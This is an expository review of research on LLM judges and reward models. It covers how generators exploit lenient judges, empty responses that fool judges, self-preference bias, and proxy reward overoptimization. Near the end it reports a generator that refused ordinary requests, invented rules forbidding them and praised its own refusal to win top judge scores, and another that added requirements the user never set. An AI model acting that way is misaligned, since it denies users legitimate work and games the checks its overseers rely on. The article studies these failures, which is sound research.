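Zhou's pass rates can be broken down by counting answers. Before training, 209 of every 1,000 answers were correct and 791 were wrong. The judge accepted about 201 of the correct answers and 515 of the wrong ones, which makes 716, the pass rate of 0.72. If *a* is the accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and *m* the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

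$$\text{pass rate} - \text{accuracy} = (1-a)f - am$$

The gap is largest, at 1 − *a*, when the judge accepts every wrong answer (*f* = 1) and rejects no correct one (*m* = 0). At an accuracy of 0.20, the largest possible gap is 0.80, and Zhou observed 0.74. After training, the judge accepted 938 of every 1,000 answers but only 202 were correct, so it must have accepted at least 736 of the 798 wrong ones.

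The bound only restates the fact that a judge can't accept more than 100% of the answers, but it is useful for seeing which models are exposed. Zhou deliberately lowered accuracy on GSM8K to 0.20, which is very low for that benchmark, by switching off the model's extended reasoning. In a single run with the reasoning switched on, using a variant of the problems, accuracy started at 0.84, which put the ceiling on the gap at 0.16, and the observed gap was 0.09. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that the model mostly got right, the judge was slightly too strict.

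The main result therefore comes from a model made to work badly, but Zhou also found a sizeable gap without that handicap. A smaller Qwen3 model, reasoning freely, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judged them itself. Choosing a program that the judge rated highest, rather than one at random, raised the gap from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share of chosen programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. This experiment involved only selection, with no training. When Zhou repeated the GSM8K training with a model from Google's Gemma family, the pass rate rose in three of five runs and stayed about the same in the other two, so the outcome also depends on chance.

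### Solving before judging

Zhou's explanation is that once a judge has seen an answer, it scores how plausible the answer looks. The judge in the main experiment could do the sums, getting 93% of the problems right when it solved them without seeing the generator's answers. But when Zhou showed it an answer and told it to work out the problem before scoring, it accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers.

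The small change that worked was requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing, and to pass a response only if the two answers matched. The judge could still see the generator's answer throughout, and it now accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers.

Under this rule, a wrong answer passes only if the judge independently makes the same mistake. If a judge that solves 93% of the problems does equally well on the ones the generator got wrong, it should accept at most 7% of wrong answers, and fewer in practice because there are many ways to get a problem wrong. An acceptance rate of 71.9% is far above that limit, and Zhou concludes that the judge's supposedly independent working had followed the answer it was shown.

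Some of the improvement may come from giving the judge more room to reason. In the Gemma experiment, Zhou gave the judge 2,048 tokens, or word fragments, when it had to solve the problem first, but only 256 when it scored an answer directly. The extra tokens alone would probably help the judge catch more mistakes, and in this experiment Zhou doesn't separate their effect from that of solving the problem first.

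A judge's own answer can also be wrong. Committing to an answer made results slightly worse for the small model that judged its own programs, because most of its solutions failed. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same problem with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote short programs, and the search kept those that did best on a combination of visible tests and a score from Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests then showed which programs worked.

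One task was to merge ranges of numbers that overlap or touch. The search settled on programs that also merged 1–2 with 3–4, which neither overlap nor touch. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored well but failed the hidden tests. The judge had found the faulty line and cited it as a reason for full marks. When the judge had to commit to its own solution first, the number of such programs fell to 0 in both runs.

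On another task, reading durations written as text, the same rule raised the number of such programs from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution accepted badly written durations it should have rejected, and programs with the same fault matched it. The results come from two runs on each of four small tasks, and only these two showed any effect. Gozel also asked the judges to solve the tasks directly. Opus 4.8 solved the range-merging task in one of three attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, solved it every time, and as a judge it wrongly accepted only 4 of 96 programs. A developer can therefore learn a lot about whether to trust a judge on a task by asking it to solve the task.

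### Judges that have the correct answer

A judge that has the answer key can still accept a response that contains no answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, the correct answer and a response, and asked them only to decide whether the response matched the answer. The researchers submitted ten responses that contained no answer. Averaged over five sets of questions, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted them 66.8% of the time and GPT-4o 14.6%.

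Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem by accident while training a generator with the Qwen model as judge. The generator's responses shrank to a few stock phrases, which the judge scored at about 90% accuracy.

They suspect that large judges sometimes solve the question themselves and compare the answer key with their own solution instead of with the response. In support of this, removing the question from the judge's instructions cut the Qwen model's acceptance rate for empty responses to GSM8K problems from 87.6% to zero. On a set of more open questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation is incomplete. It still fits with Zhou's result, since solving the problem helps only if the judge then compares its solution with the response.

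This weakness is fixable. Zhao and colleagues trained two judges on 20,000 additional examples of empty openings labelled as wrong, and both then rejected nearly all the test responses, including ones unlike those in the training set. Newer judges vary in how often they accept empty responses. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), one recent Qwen model accepted each empty response on at most 1.5% of problems, while another accepted one of the responses on 84.7%.

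Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, describes a subtler failure. Su trained several models to answer factual questions, using GPT-4o to compare each response with the correct answer. In one of 16 runs, judged accuracy on a separate set of questions jumped from about 5% to about 95% within a few hundred training steps. The model had learned a heavily structured layout, and GPT-4o had become much more likely to accept its wrong answers.

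At the end of that run, Su checked 150 responses for the correct answer or its main words. GPT-4o had accepted 31.3% of them, well below the peak, but only 6.7% of all 150 contained the correct answer. Of the responses that GPT-4o accepted, 85% did not contain it. Before training, 8.0% of the model's responses had contained the correct answer, so the model learned nothing about the questions from training. Su later switched to much shorter judging instructions and hasn't seen the problem again, although a failure that appeared in one run out of 16 could easily fail to recur by chance.

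Checking for the correct words is itself a crude test. In *SanSi* (2026), a model's exact-match score fell from 32.5% to 9.6% during training, while a more flexible grader marked about as many of its answers correct as before. The model had started to write longer answers. For example, "Dr. Socrates (1935)" failed the exact-match test because the answer key had only the film's title. Most people would agree with the grader, but they would be judging the answer by what the question asked, which is a different standard from matching the key. Zhou's answers are whole numbers, which leave much less room for the two standards to disagree.

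### When several judges agree

Since one judge might be fooled, Zhou gave the 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers to judges from other companies and to a larger Qwen model. The table shows the share of these answers that each judge accepted in one of the three runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the generator itself | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
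| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma together, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

The generator had trained only on its own verdicts, but every judge in the table accepted its wrong answers more often after the training, so a model's bias toward its own answers cannot fully explain the effect. An experiment that used the 14-billion-parameter judge as its standard would have counted most of these wrong answers as correct.

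The panel's 55% comes from its best run, and the average over three runs was 65%. The failure is mostly due to how lenient each judge had become, and only partly to shared blind spots. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, all three would still have accepted 0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92, or about 48%, of the wrong answers.

By then, unanimous approval was almost no evidence that an answer was correct. All three judges accepted 581 wrong answers and, going by Zhou's rates, about 170 correct ones, so an answer with all three votes had roughly a 23% chance of being correct, compared with 20% for an answer picked at random. Before training, a unanimously approved answer had a 31% chance. When the Qwen3-4B judge solved the problems without seeing the responses, a response that matched its answer had about a 96% chance of being correct. Agreement is much better evidence when the parties reach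 their answers separately than when they all react to the same persuasive text.

Training against the whole panel didn't help. The generator learned to satisfy all three judges at once, and the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. For Qwen3-14B, which was not used in training, the share rose from 56% to 85%.

Asking the same judge repeatedly is not reliably safer. Su had GPT-4o grade the suspicious responses five times, and at least 95% of them received the same grade every time. Zhao and colleagues let judges reason at length and took the majority of five verdicts. This cut the large Qwen model's acceptance of empty responses from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised a smaller Qwen model's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Ding (2026) cautions against treating agreement as accuracy in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, since a shared bias can also produce agreement.

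High agreement with people can also be misleading. The large Qwen judge, which accepted two-thirds of the empty responses, matched human verdicts on 500 ordinary responses with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Ordinary responses rarely resemble the empty ones, so the comparison with people could not reveal this weakness.

Researchers had already seen the limits of agreement among reward models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) built groups of five reward models that differed in their random starting points and in the samples of text they first learned from. Combining the five scores helped. When the researchers used reward models to choose the best of several summaries, a larger reward model preferred a group's choice to an ordinary summary 90% of the time, compared with 85% for a single model's choice.

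But every reward model in a group failed to penalize some habits. Generators trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong. Generators trained to be helpful put about half of their replies into a list format that only 8% of the replies in the reward models' training data used. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the reward models disagree about borderline responses, but can all extend the same pattern too far when a generator's responses differ greatly from the training examples. Disagreement among reward models is therefore a useful warning, but they may agree only because they learned the same pattern.

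### Errors on either view

Zhou's experiment supports the error view with a clear case of a generator raising its score by producing mistakes. Before training, the judge accepted 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones, so its seemingly sensible preference for plausible working gave some help in telling them apart. After training, it accepted 97% of correct answers and 91% of wrong ones. The generator had learned to produce working that looked correct but wasn't, and the preference had become almost useless as a guide to correctness.

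Someone who holds the judged-quality view can accept all of this, since one bad example doesn't make every exploitable preference an error. They might add that plausible working was a sign of a correct answer until the generator trained on it. A supporter of the error view will reply, as with the preference for direct answers, that the rule was faulty all along. The two sides disagree about what to call the preference, but both can use the same hidden check to find every mistake.

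Most tasks that need a judge have no such check, and even when a task has a definite outcome, the judge may have no evidence of it. In *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of AI systems that operate computers, 88% of the judges' errors were wrong acceptances, concentrated in applications where they couldn't verify the result. The lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found are even harder to assess. The researchers regard the high reward for them as spurious, and the jump from 8% to half is certainly suspicious, but there is no answer key for how many replies should contain a list.

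The best defence has the same limit. Zhou's method needs a final answer that can be matched exactly, and Zhou leaves open-ended responses to future work. Gozel examined 27 sets of judging instructions from popular software and set three aside because they concerned subjective tasks, where committing to an answer in advance has no clear meaning. For example, a judge could write its own advice on whether a used car is worth the price before reading anyone else's, but a difference between the two alone wouldn't make either wrong.

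## Judges that prefer their own answers

In Zhou's main experiment, the same model wrote the answers and judged them, so it may have favoured its own work. Researchers call this *self-preference*, and for years they mostly treated it as a bias. More recent studies have used tasks with answer keys to separate cases where the judge prefers its own answer because it is better from cases where the preference is unjustified.

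### Self-preference as a bias

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles. Each model then compared its own summaries with summaries by the other models and by people, seeing every pair in both orders. All three tended to favour their own. GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing better increased their preference for it. The researchers took this as initial evidence that models prefer their own text because they recognise it.

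Panickssery and colleagues describe self-preference as a model rating its own text higher than text from other sources when human annotators consider them equally good. But their experiment had no human ratings of quality, and they concede that self-preference is justifiable if the model's summary is better.

The judges' average confidences offer indirect evidence of a bias. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's with an average confidence of 0.7, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own with 0.6. If the two judges had identical opinions, their confidences would add up to 1, but these add up to 1.3. The real totals also exceeded 1, so on some articles each model preferred its own summary. If one of the two summaries is better, one of the judges is wrong, but the total doesn't show which.

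### Legitimate and harmful self-preference

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, studied this preference on tasks with known answers. Each of 11 judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared its own answers with those of the same seven models, which ranged from very small ones to GPT-4o. The questions came from MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge) and MBPP+ (short programming tasks with automatic tests). A judge could declare a tie, and the researchers also counted a tie if it picked different winners when the order of the answers changed.

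They then defined two measures, both limited to questions on which exactly one of the two answers is correct:

- The *legitimate self-preference ratio* starts from the questions on which the judge prefers its own answer. It is the share of these on which the judge's answer is correct.
- The *harmful self-preference propensity* starts from the questions on which the other model's answer is correct. It is the share of these on which the judge still prefers its own.

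Suppose there are 200 such questions, and the judge's answer is correct on 190 of them. It prefers its own answer on 186 of those 190 and on 9 of the 10 it gets wrong, or 195 times in total. The legitimate ratio is 186 out of 195, or 95%, while the harmful propensity is 9 out of 10, or 90%. Both can be high because a strong model produces few wrong answers to prefer.

On MATH500, about 95% to 97% of the self-preference of the strongest Qwen and Llama judges was legitimate. But when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and the other model was right, it still preferred its own answer 86% of the time. The 86% is an average over the seven other models, ranging from 50% against Mistral-Small to 100% against five of them. It is based on few problems, because a model this strong rarely fails where a much weaker one succeeds.

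Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models prefer themselves mostly for good reason. But a judge can have a high legitimate ratio without comparing the answers. The table gives Qwen2.5-72B's MMLU results against the weakest and strongest models it faced.

| Other model | Legitimate ratio | Harmful propensity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 92.7% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 20.7% |

Against the small Llama model, Qwen2.5-72B always preferred its own answer when that answer was wrong and the Llama model's was right. Such cases were rare, so 92.7% of its self-preference was legitimate. These figures imply that a judge that always chose its own answer without reading either one would have been right about 93% of the time, compared with 90.8% for Qwen2.5-72B. Against GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B chose the other answer much more often when its own was wrong, but when it did prefer its own answer,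 it was wrong more often than right.

The same effect complicates another of the paper's findings, that better generators are better judges. Across the 11 judges, the correlation between accuracy in answering and accuracy in judging was between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the task. Some of that correlation comes from the test design, since the judge always compares its own answer with another. If every model simply picked its own answer, the stronger models would still score higher as judges, because their answers are right more often.

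Supporters of the judged-quality view can cite the 95%, while supporters of the error view can cite the 86% and treat "prefer my own answer" as another faulty rule of thumb, like "answer directly".

### Reasoning before the verdict

In those experiments, the judges gave their verdicts immediately. Chen and colleagues also let five of them reason step by step first, and they tested five related models that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. The table shows the harmful propensity for some of these judges.

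| Judge and task | Immediate verdict | Step-by-step reasoning | Related model, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 56.9% | 19.3% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MATH500 | 71.0% | 56.2% | 34.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MMLU | 76.0% | 57.1% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MBPP+ | 50.2% | 30.1% | 5.4% |

The middle column is the cleaner comparison, because the long-reasoning models also wrote their own answers and so made different mistakes. This test didn't include Qwen2.5-72B, the judge with the 86% propensity.

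Reasoning seems to help more here than in Zhou's experiment, where a judge told to solve the problem first still accepted most wrong answers. That may be because Chen and colleagues' judges had a correct answer to compare with the wrong one.

### Another model's wrong answer

A judge that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two solutions is right. It may therefore prefer its own wrong answer without favouring itself, and it might choose a wrong answer from any source, as the judges in Zhou's experiments did.

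Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this:

1. They took a question that the judge had got wrong and a second model had got right.
2. They recorded the probability that the judge gave to its own wrong answer when comparing it with the right one.
3. They replaced the judge's answer with a wrong answer from a third model and recorded the probability again, averaging over several such models where they could.
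4. They subtracted the second probability from the first.

If a judge gives its own wrong answers a 60% probability of being correct and other models' wrong answers 55%, only 5 percentage points could be favouritism. The other 55 reflect poor judging regardless of who wrote the answer.

The paper also explains why the test concentrates on wrong answers. It defines a judge's bias as the rate at which it prefers its own answers minus the rate at which they deserve to win. Let *A* be the judge's accuracy, meaning the share of comparisons in which its answer is the better one. Let *I* be the illegitimate rate, at which it prefers its own answer when that answer is worse, and *L* the legitimate rate, at which it prefers its own answer when that answer is better. Then

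$$\text{bias} = (1-A)\,I - A\,(1-L)$$

The first term is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers its own answer although it is worse, and the second is the share in which the judge rejects its own answer although it is better. With an accuracy of 0.7, an illegitimate rate of 0.6 and a legitimate rate of 0.9, the first term is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and the second is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, so the bias is 0.11. In 100 comparisons, the judge prefers its own answer 81 times, although that answer is better only 70 times.

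The two terms can offset each other. If the legitimate rate fell to 0.75, the bias would be only 0.005, even though the judge would prefer its own worse answers as often as before. Roytburg and colleagues therefore apply their control only to the illegitimate rate. That rate corresponds to Chen and colleagues' harmful propensity, but the legitimate rate differs from their legitimate ratio. In the original example, the rate is 0.9 and the ratio is 63 out of 81, or 78%.

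### How much self-preference survives

Roytburg et al. repeated four earlier studies with the control added, including those by Panickssery et al. and Chen et al. Over 37,448 comparisons, they attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to poor judging, leaving 10.4% unexplained. The abstract could be misread as giving 89.6% as the share that remains after the control, but in the introduction and conclusion, it is the share explained by poor judging.

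The average covers very different judges. The table shows the probability that each judge gave to the worse answer, depending on who wrote it.

| Judge and task | Its own worse answer | Other models' worse answers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
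| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the control removes the evidence of favouritism on these two tasks, because the model often chooses its own wrong answers but chooses other models' wrong answers just as often. On MATH500, only 2 of the 11 judges still had a statistically significant preference for their own wrong answers after the control, compared with 7 of 11 on MMLU. Most of the largest differences are in the larger models. Qwen2.5-72B is one of the two judges on MATH500, though the paper lists only 20 wrong answers for it. Its 54.1% is also an average probability, while the 86% from Chen and colleagues is a share of verdicts, so the two aren't directly comparable.

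The 89.6% figure matches the average of the percentage drops that the paper lists for every task except news summaries. Some of those drops exceed 100% because the judge preferred other models' wrong answers to its own. They offset smaller drops for judges such as Llama-3.3-70B, which kept more than a third of its apparent self-preference on MMLU.

A judge might also favour its own wrong answer because it would make the same mistake again, rather than because it favours its own writing. To check this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis for the tasks with answer keys, using only substitutes that reached the same wrong answer as the judge. The three largest differences, averaged over those tasks, were 8 points for Qwen2.5-72B, 12 for Qwen2.5-32B and 13 for Llama-3.3-70B. Sharing a wrong answer therefore doesn't explain all of the remaining preference, and the judge still seems to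 favour something about its own version of the mistake.

If a judge prefers wrong answers whoever wrote them, the developer needs a better judge or an answer key, because another model of similar ability won't help much. If the judge overrates its own writing, an equally able judge from another company could remove that part of the problem. A generator can exploit poor judging with any convincing mistake, but it can exploit favouritism only by writing like the judge.

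Roytburg and colleagues also tested step-by-step reasoning and are less optimistic about it than Chen and colleagues. They describe the benefits as inconsistent and report that Qwen models sometimes favoured themselves more after reasoning. On MATH500, the difference between Qwen2.5-7B's own wrong answers and other models' rose from 9.4 to 18.9 points. They also write that the difference rose on MMLU, but their results show that it fell there for all five judges, and for 11 of the 15 combinations of judge and task overall. The number of wrong answers differs greatly with and without reasoning, so these comparisons are rough.

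The two papers also measure different things. Chen and colleagues found that judges choose their own wrong answers less often after reasoning. That could be because reasoning helps judges spot anyone's mistakes, without reducing any favouritism towards their own answers.

### When a panel replaces the answer key

Chen and colleagues give two reasons to expect their findings to carry over to tasks without an answer key, such as writing summaries or giving advice. First, the likely causes of self-preference, such as a model's familiarity with its own style or side effects of its training, come from the model, so they should affect any task. Second, many open-ended tasks have parts that someone can check, such as the factual claims and logical consistency of a persuasive essay.

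Both reasons make it likely that self-preference on open-ended tasks is also a mixture of sound and unsound verdicts. They don't help separate the two, because both of Chen and colleagues' measures require questions with exactly one correct answer, so neither applies to a choice between two factually accurate essays.

Researchers without an answer key usually use a *gold judge*, a scorer they treat as correct. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures self-preference as how often a judge prefers its own responses minus how often a gold judge prefers them. If a judge prefers its own responses 80% of the time and the gold judge prefers them 65% of the time, the score is 15 percentage points. The paper supports its gold judgements with a human study.

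Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the same tasks, using a majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the standard. More self-preference remained than in mathematics. It was still significant for five of eight judges on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, and for every judge they tested on translation and truthfulness. The three panel models agreed only moderately, with kappas between 0.60 and 0.68, and Roytburg and colleagues warn against treating the panel's votes as definitive.

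The control is also weaker here because two summaries that both lose to a third can differ greatly in quality, whereas two wrong final answers to a mathematics problem are equally wrong. In the news-summary experiment, the substitutes for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B. GPT-4 may have given them more credit than its own summaries because they were better. GPT-4's score of −17.8 is therefore weak evidence that the self-preference Panickssery and colleagues reported did not exist.

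A second problem would remain even if the summaries were perfectly matched. Suppose a judge values short, direct advice about used cars and writes that way itself, while the panel values thoroughness. The judge prefers its own short reply to the thorough one the panel chose. When the researchers replace the judge's reply with a rambling one that the panel also rejected, the judge rates it poorly. Under the control, this would count as favouritism, even though the judge would have rated a short reply from anyone just as highly. A model's writing tends to reflect the standard it has learned, so its own answers will often do well by that standard. In mathematics, an answer key settles which answer is correct regardless of the judge's standard, but here the panel's preference is only another standard.

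*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much eight recent models from four companies favour their own answers. Each model answered 620 questions that practising doctors had asked, then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who wrote them. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. All eight judges favoured their own answers, including two whose answers usually came last.

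Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also gave its answers the best average rank, about second place, so it could raise them by only about one position. GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have raised its own answers further. The reported figures imply that it put them in about second place on average, while the other judges put them in about fifth.

Because every judge ranks the same answers, a model can't appear biased merely by writing better ones. But the comparison doesn't show that the panel is right, and the panel isn't neutral, since each member also moves its own answer up, which pushes the others down. If the judges otherwise agreed, this effect would account for roughly 0.15 of the 1.22 positions.

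Showing the judges who wrote each answer reduced the gap by only 0.09 positions, so they must be responding mainly to something in the text. Ansari and colleagues suggest style, formatting or ways of reasoning. Some of these could be harmless habits that the judge shares, and others could be things doctors want in an answer, such as a particular kind of evidence. The physicians' review of the answers is incomplete, so it remains unknown whether GPT-5.6 Sol's answers deserve second place or fifth.

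## A scorer trained to copy another judge

The studies of self-preference used a gold judge only to measure bias, but other experiments are built around one. Researchers declare one scorer correct, train a second scorer to copy its judgments, and then use the copy to train a generator. Any difference between the two scorers is by definition an error in the copy, so the researchers can measure errors even on poems or advice, which have no answer key.

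### The gold score rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced this design because human judgements were too expensive. They wanted to know how quality changes as a generator is optimised, which meant detecting small differences across a very large number of responses. They therefore replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters from an earlier OpenAI project and treated its scores as the truth. The experiment had three steps:

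1. The gold model scored pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the researchers marked the one with the higher score as preferred. This gave them 100,000 comparisons.
2. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on these comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
3. They optimised a generator against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

The experiments optimised against the proxy using *best-of-n* sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the generator writes n responses and the proxy picks one, so nothing is trained. With both methods, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

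Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the gold score for each method. They measured how far the generator had moved by the distance d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised generator and the original one. The gold score R starts at 0, and the fitted curves are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient α represents the gain from optimisation, and β represents the loss that eventually overtakes it. Each method and each proxy has its own values. For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on the number of responses:

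$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

If α is 1 and β is 0.25 (invented values), the gold score is d − 0.25d², which is highest at d = α/(2β) = 2.

| Responses to choose from | KL divergence | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The proxy's highest-scoring response out of 22,000 is no better, by the gold model's scores, than its highest-scoring response out of 6. The proxy's own scores would still show an improvement.

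The curve for reinforcement learning peaks where log d = α/β − 1. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the peak is at a distance of about 2.7, or a KL divergence of about 7.4. The coefficients aren't comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves the generator much further for the same change in score. Gao and colleagues note that this curve probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

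Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and its predictions held when they tested it with up to 60,000. They also found that β shrinks smoothly as the proxy gets larger. In the invented example, halving β would move the peak from a distance of 2 to 4 and double its height.

Small random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall, because they would only slow the rise in the gold score, as in the earlier example with small errors everywhere. Gao and colleagues mainly blame the generator's drift towards kinds of text missing from the proxy's training data, where its rules of thumb stop working. Penalising the KL divergence didn't help in their experiments, because it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early.

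Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) still used this design in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They took a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained Qwen3 proxies on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The best gold score reached with these proxies grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the score by only about 40%. The researchers leave tests with human preferences and with full training of a generator to future work.

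### Copies of a reasoning judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to LLM judges. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons at length before it answers. It gave each response a whole-number score from 0 to 9, and the researchers used about 164,000 of these scores to train judges from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

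They trained the non-reasoning judges to output the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores, which is called *distillation*. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for scores close to the gold judge's.

Liu and colleagues then trained three generators (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. During training, the gold judge scored the generators' responses to 1,000 separate requests.

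With non-reasoning judges, the results looked like those of Gao and colleagues. Most generators eventually got the highest possible score, 9, from the judge they trained on, while their gold scores rose and then collapsed. The collapse occurred with all three generators and judges of every size. Larger judges raised the peak gold score and delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Nor did any of the four KL penalty strengths tested with the largest judge and the Llama generator.

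With the distilled reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster, and didn't collapse. Neither of Gao and colleagues' curves can bend upwards late like this, although Liu and colleagues plot scores against training steps rather than distance. Liu and colleagues took the sudden climb as a sign that the generators had discovered an effective strategy.

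### High scores for refusing

Liu and colleagues read 100 responses from the Llama generator trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found the same strategy in all of them. The generator refused the request and claimed that a rule forbade it. It then made up a rule to fit the request and added an assessment praising the refusal. In one case, the user had asked for a short essay on habits that help people succeed. The gold judge treated the invented rule as real in its reasoning and gave the refusal 9 out of 9.

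The gold judge was instructed to put faithful execution of the user's request first, and to rate a response very poorly if it seemed designed to win a high score. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target the strategy specifically, but the judge still failed to detect it.

The strategy also worked on a different judge. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark in which a judge, GPT-4.1 by default here, compares a model's response to a request with a baseline model's. The refusing Llama generator scored 89.6% on the creative writing section, second only to OpenAI's o3 among the existing entries and roughly level with DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2%. On the harder technical requests it scored 39.1%, still far above much larger models such as Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 9.2%.

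A second version of the experiment used a judge that compares two responses instead of scoring one. The resulting Llama generator scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical requests. It had learned to add requirements the user never set but its own response met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own and marked the other response down for missing them.

The Qwen generators did not do nearly as well on Arena-Hard-V2, so a strategy that scores well with the gold judge doesn't always transfer. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without the distillation step, the gold scores collapsed as they had with non-reasoning judges. Judges distilled from very short reasoning also led to reward hacking. So did the smallest reasoning judge, though its generators declined less than those trained on its non-reasoning counterpart.

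### Agreement before training

A developer normally chooses a judge by testing how often it agrees with a trusted standard on a fixed set of responses. Liu and colleagues did this for all their judges, using 738 examples that the gold judge had scored. The table gives the agreement as Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold scores of its generators |
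|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then collapsed |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | rose, then collapsed |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning without distillation | 86.0 | rose, then collapsed |
| Qwen3-4B, distilled reasoning | 85.9 | kept rising |
| Qwen3-8B, distilled reasoning | 89.3 | kept rising |

The judge with the highest agreement in the table led to collapse, while the one with the lowest did not. Of the two judges with agreement of about 86, one led to collapse and the other did not. Agreement therefore did not predict which copy would lead to collapse, even though the same gold judge was the standard for both measurements.

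One reason is that the responses in a fixed test differ from the ones the generator writes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines a reward model's accuracy as how often it ranks two responses in the same order as the true reward, and warns that this number can be misleading when the responses differ in this way. None of the usual test responses looks much like one that answers an essay request with an invented rule.

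Other experiments support this. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* reports that accuracy before training poorly predicted which judges generators would exploit, and that generators exploited the more accurate of two related judges more often. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, one judge was less accurate in all four settings when it gave ratings from 0 to 10 instead of true-or-false verdicts. Yet generators trained on its ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by small margins. Ratings produce fewer ties, and GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses with identical scores.

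Those better results came from tests graded by gpt-oss-120b, which also cast one of the three votes that decided which verdicts were accurate. Liu and colleagues' generators got favorable judgments from the same model by refusing to do the task. Nothing suggests that the generators with the better results did the same, but their test scores alone couldn't rule it out.

However, scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test for reward models, strongly predicted how well the models did at best-of-n selection. Results in reinforcement learning also depended on whether the generator and the reward model came from the same model family. This fits Gao and colleagues' description of best-of-n as a search close to the generator's usual behaviour, where a test on ordinary responses is most relevant. Agreement seems to be a reasonable guide to a judge only when optimisation is light.

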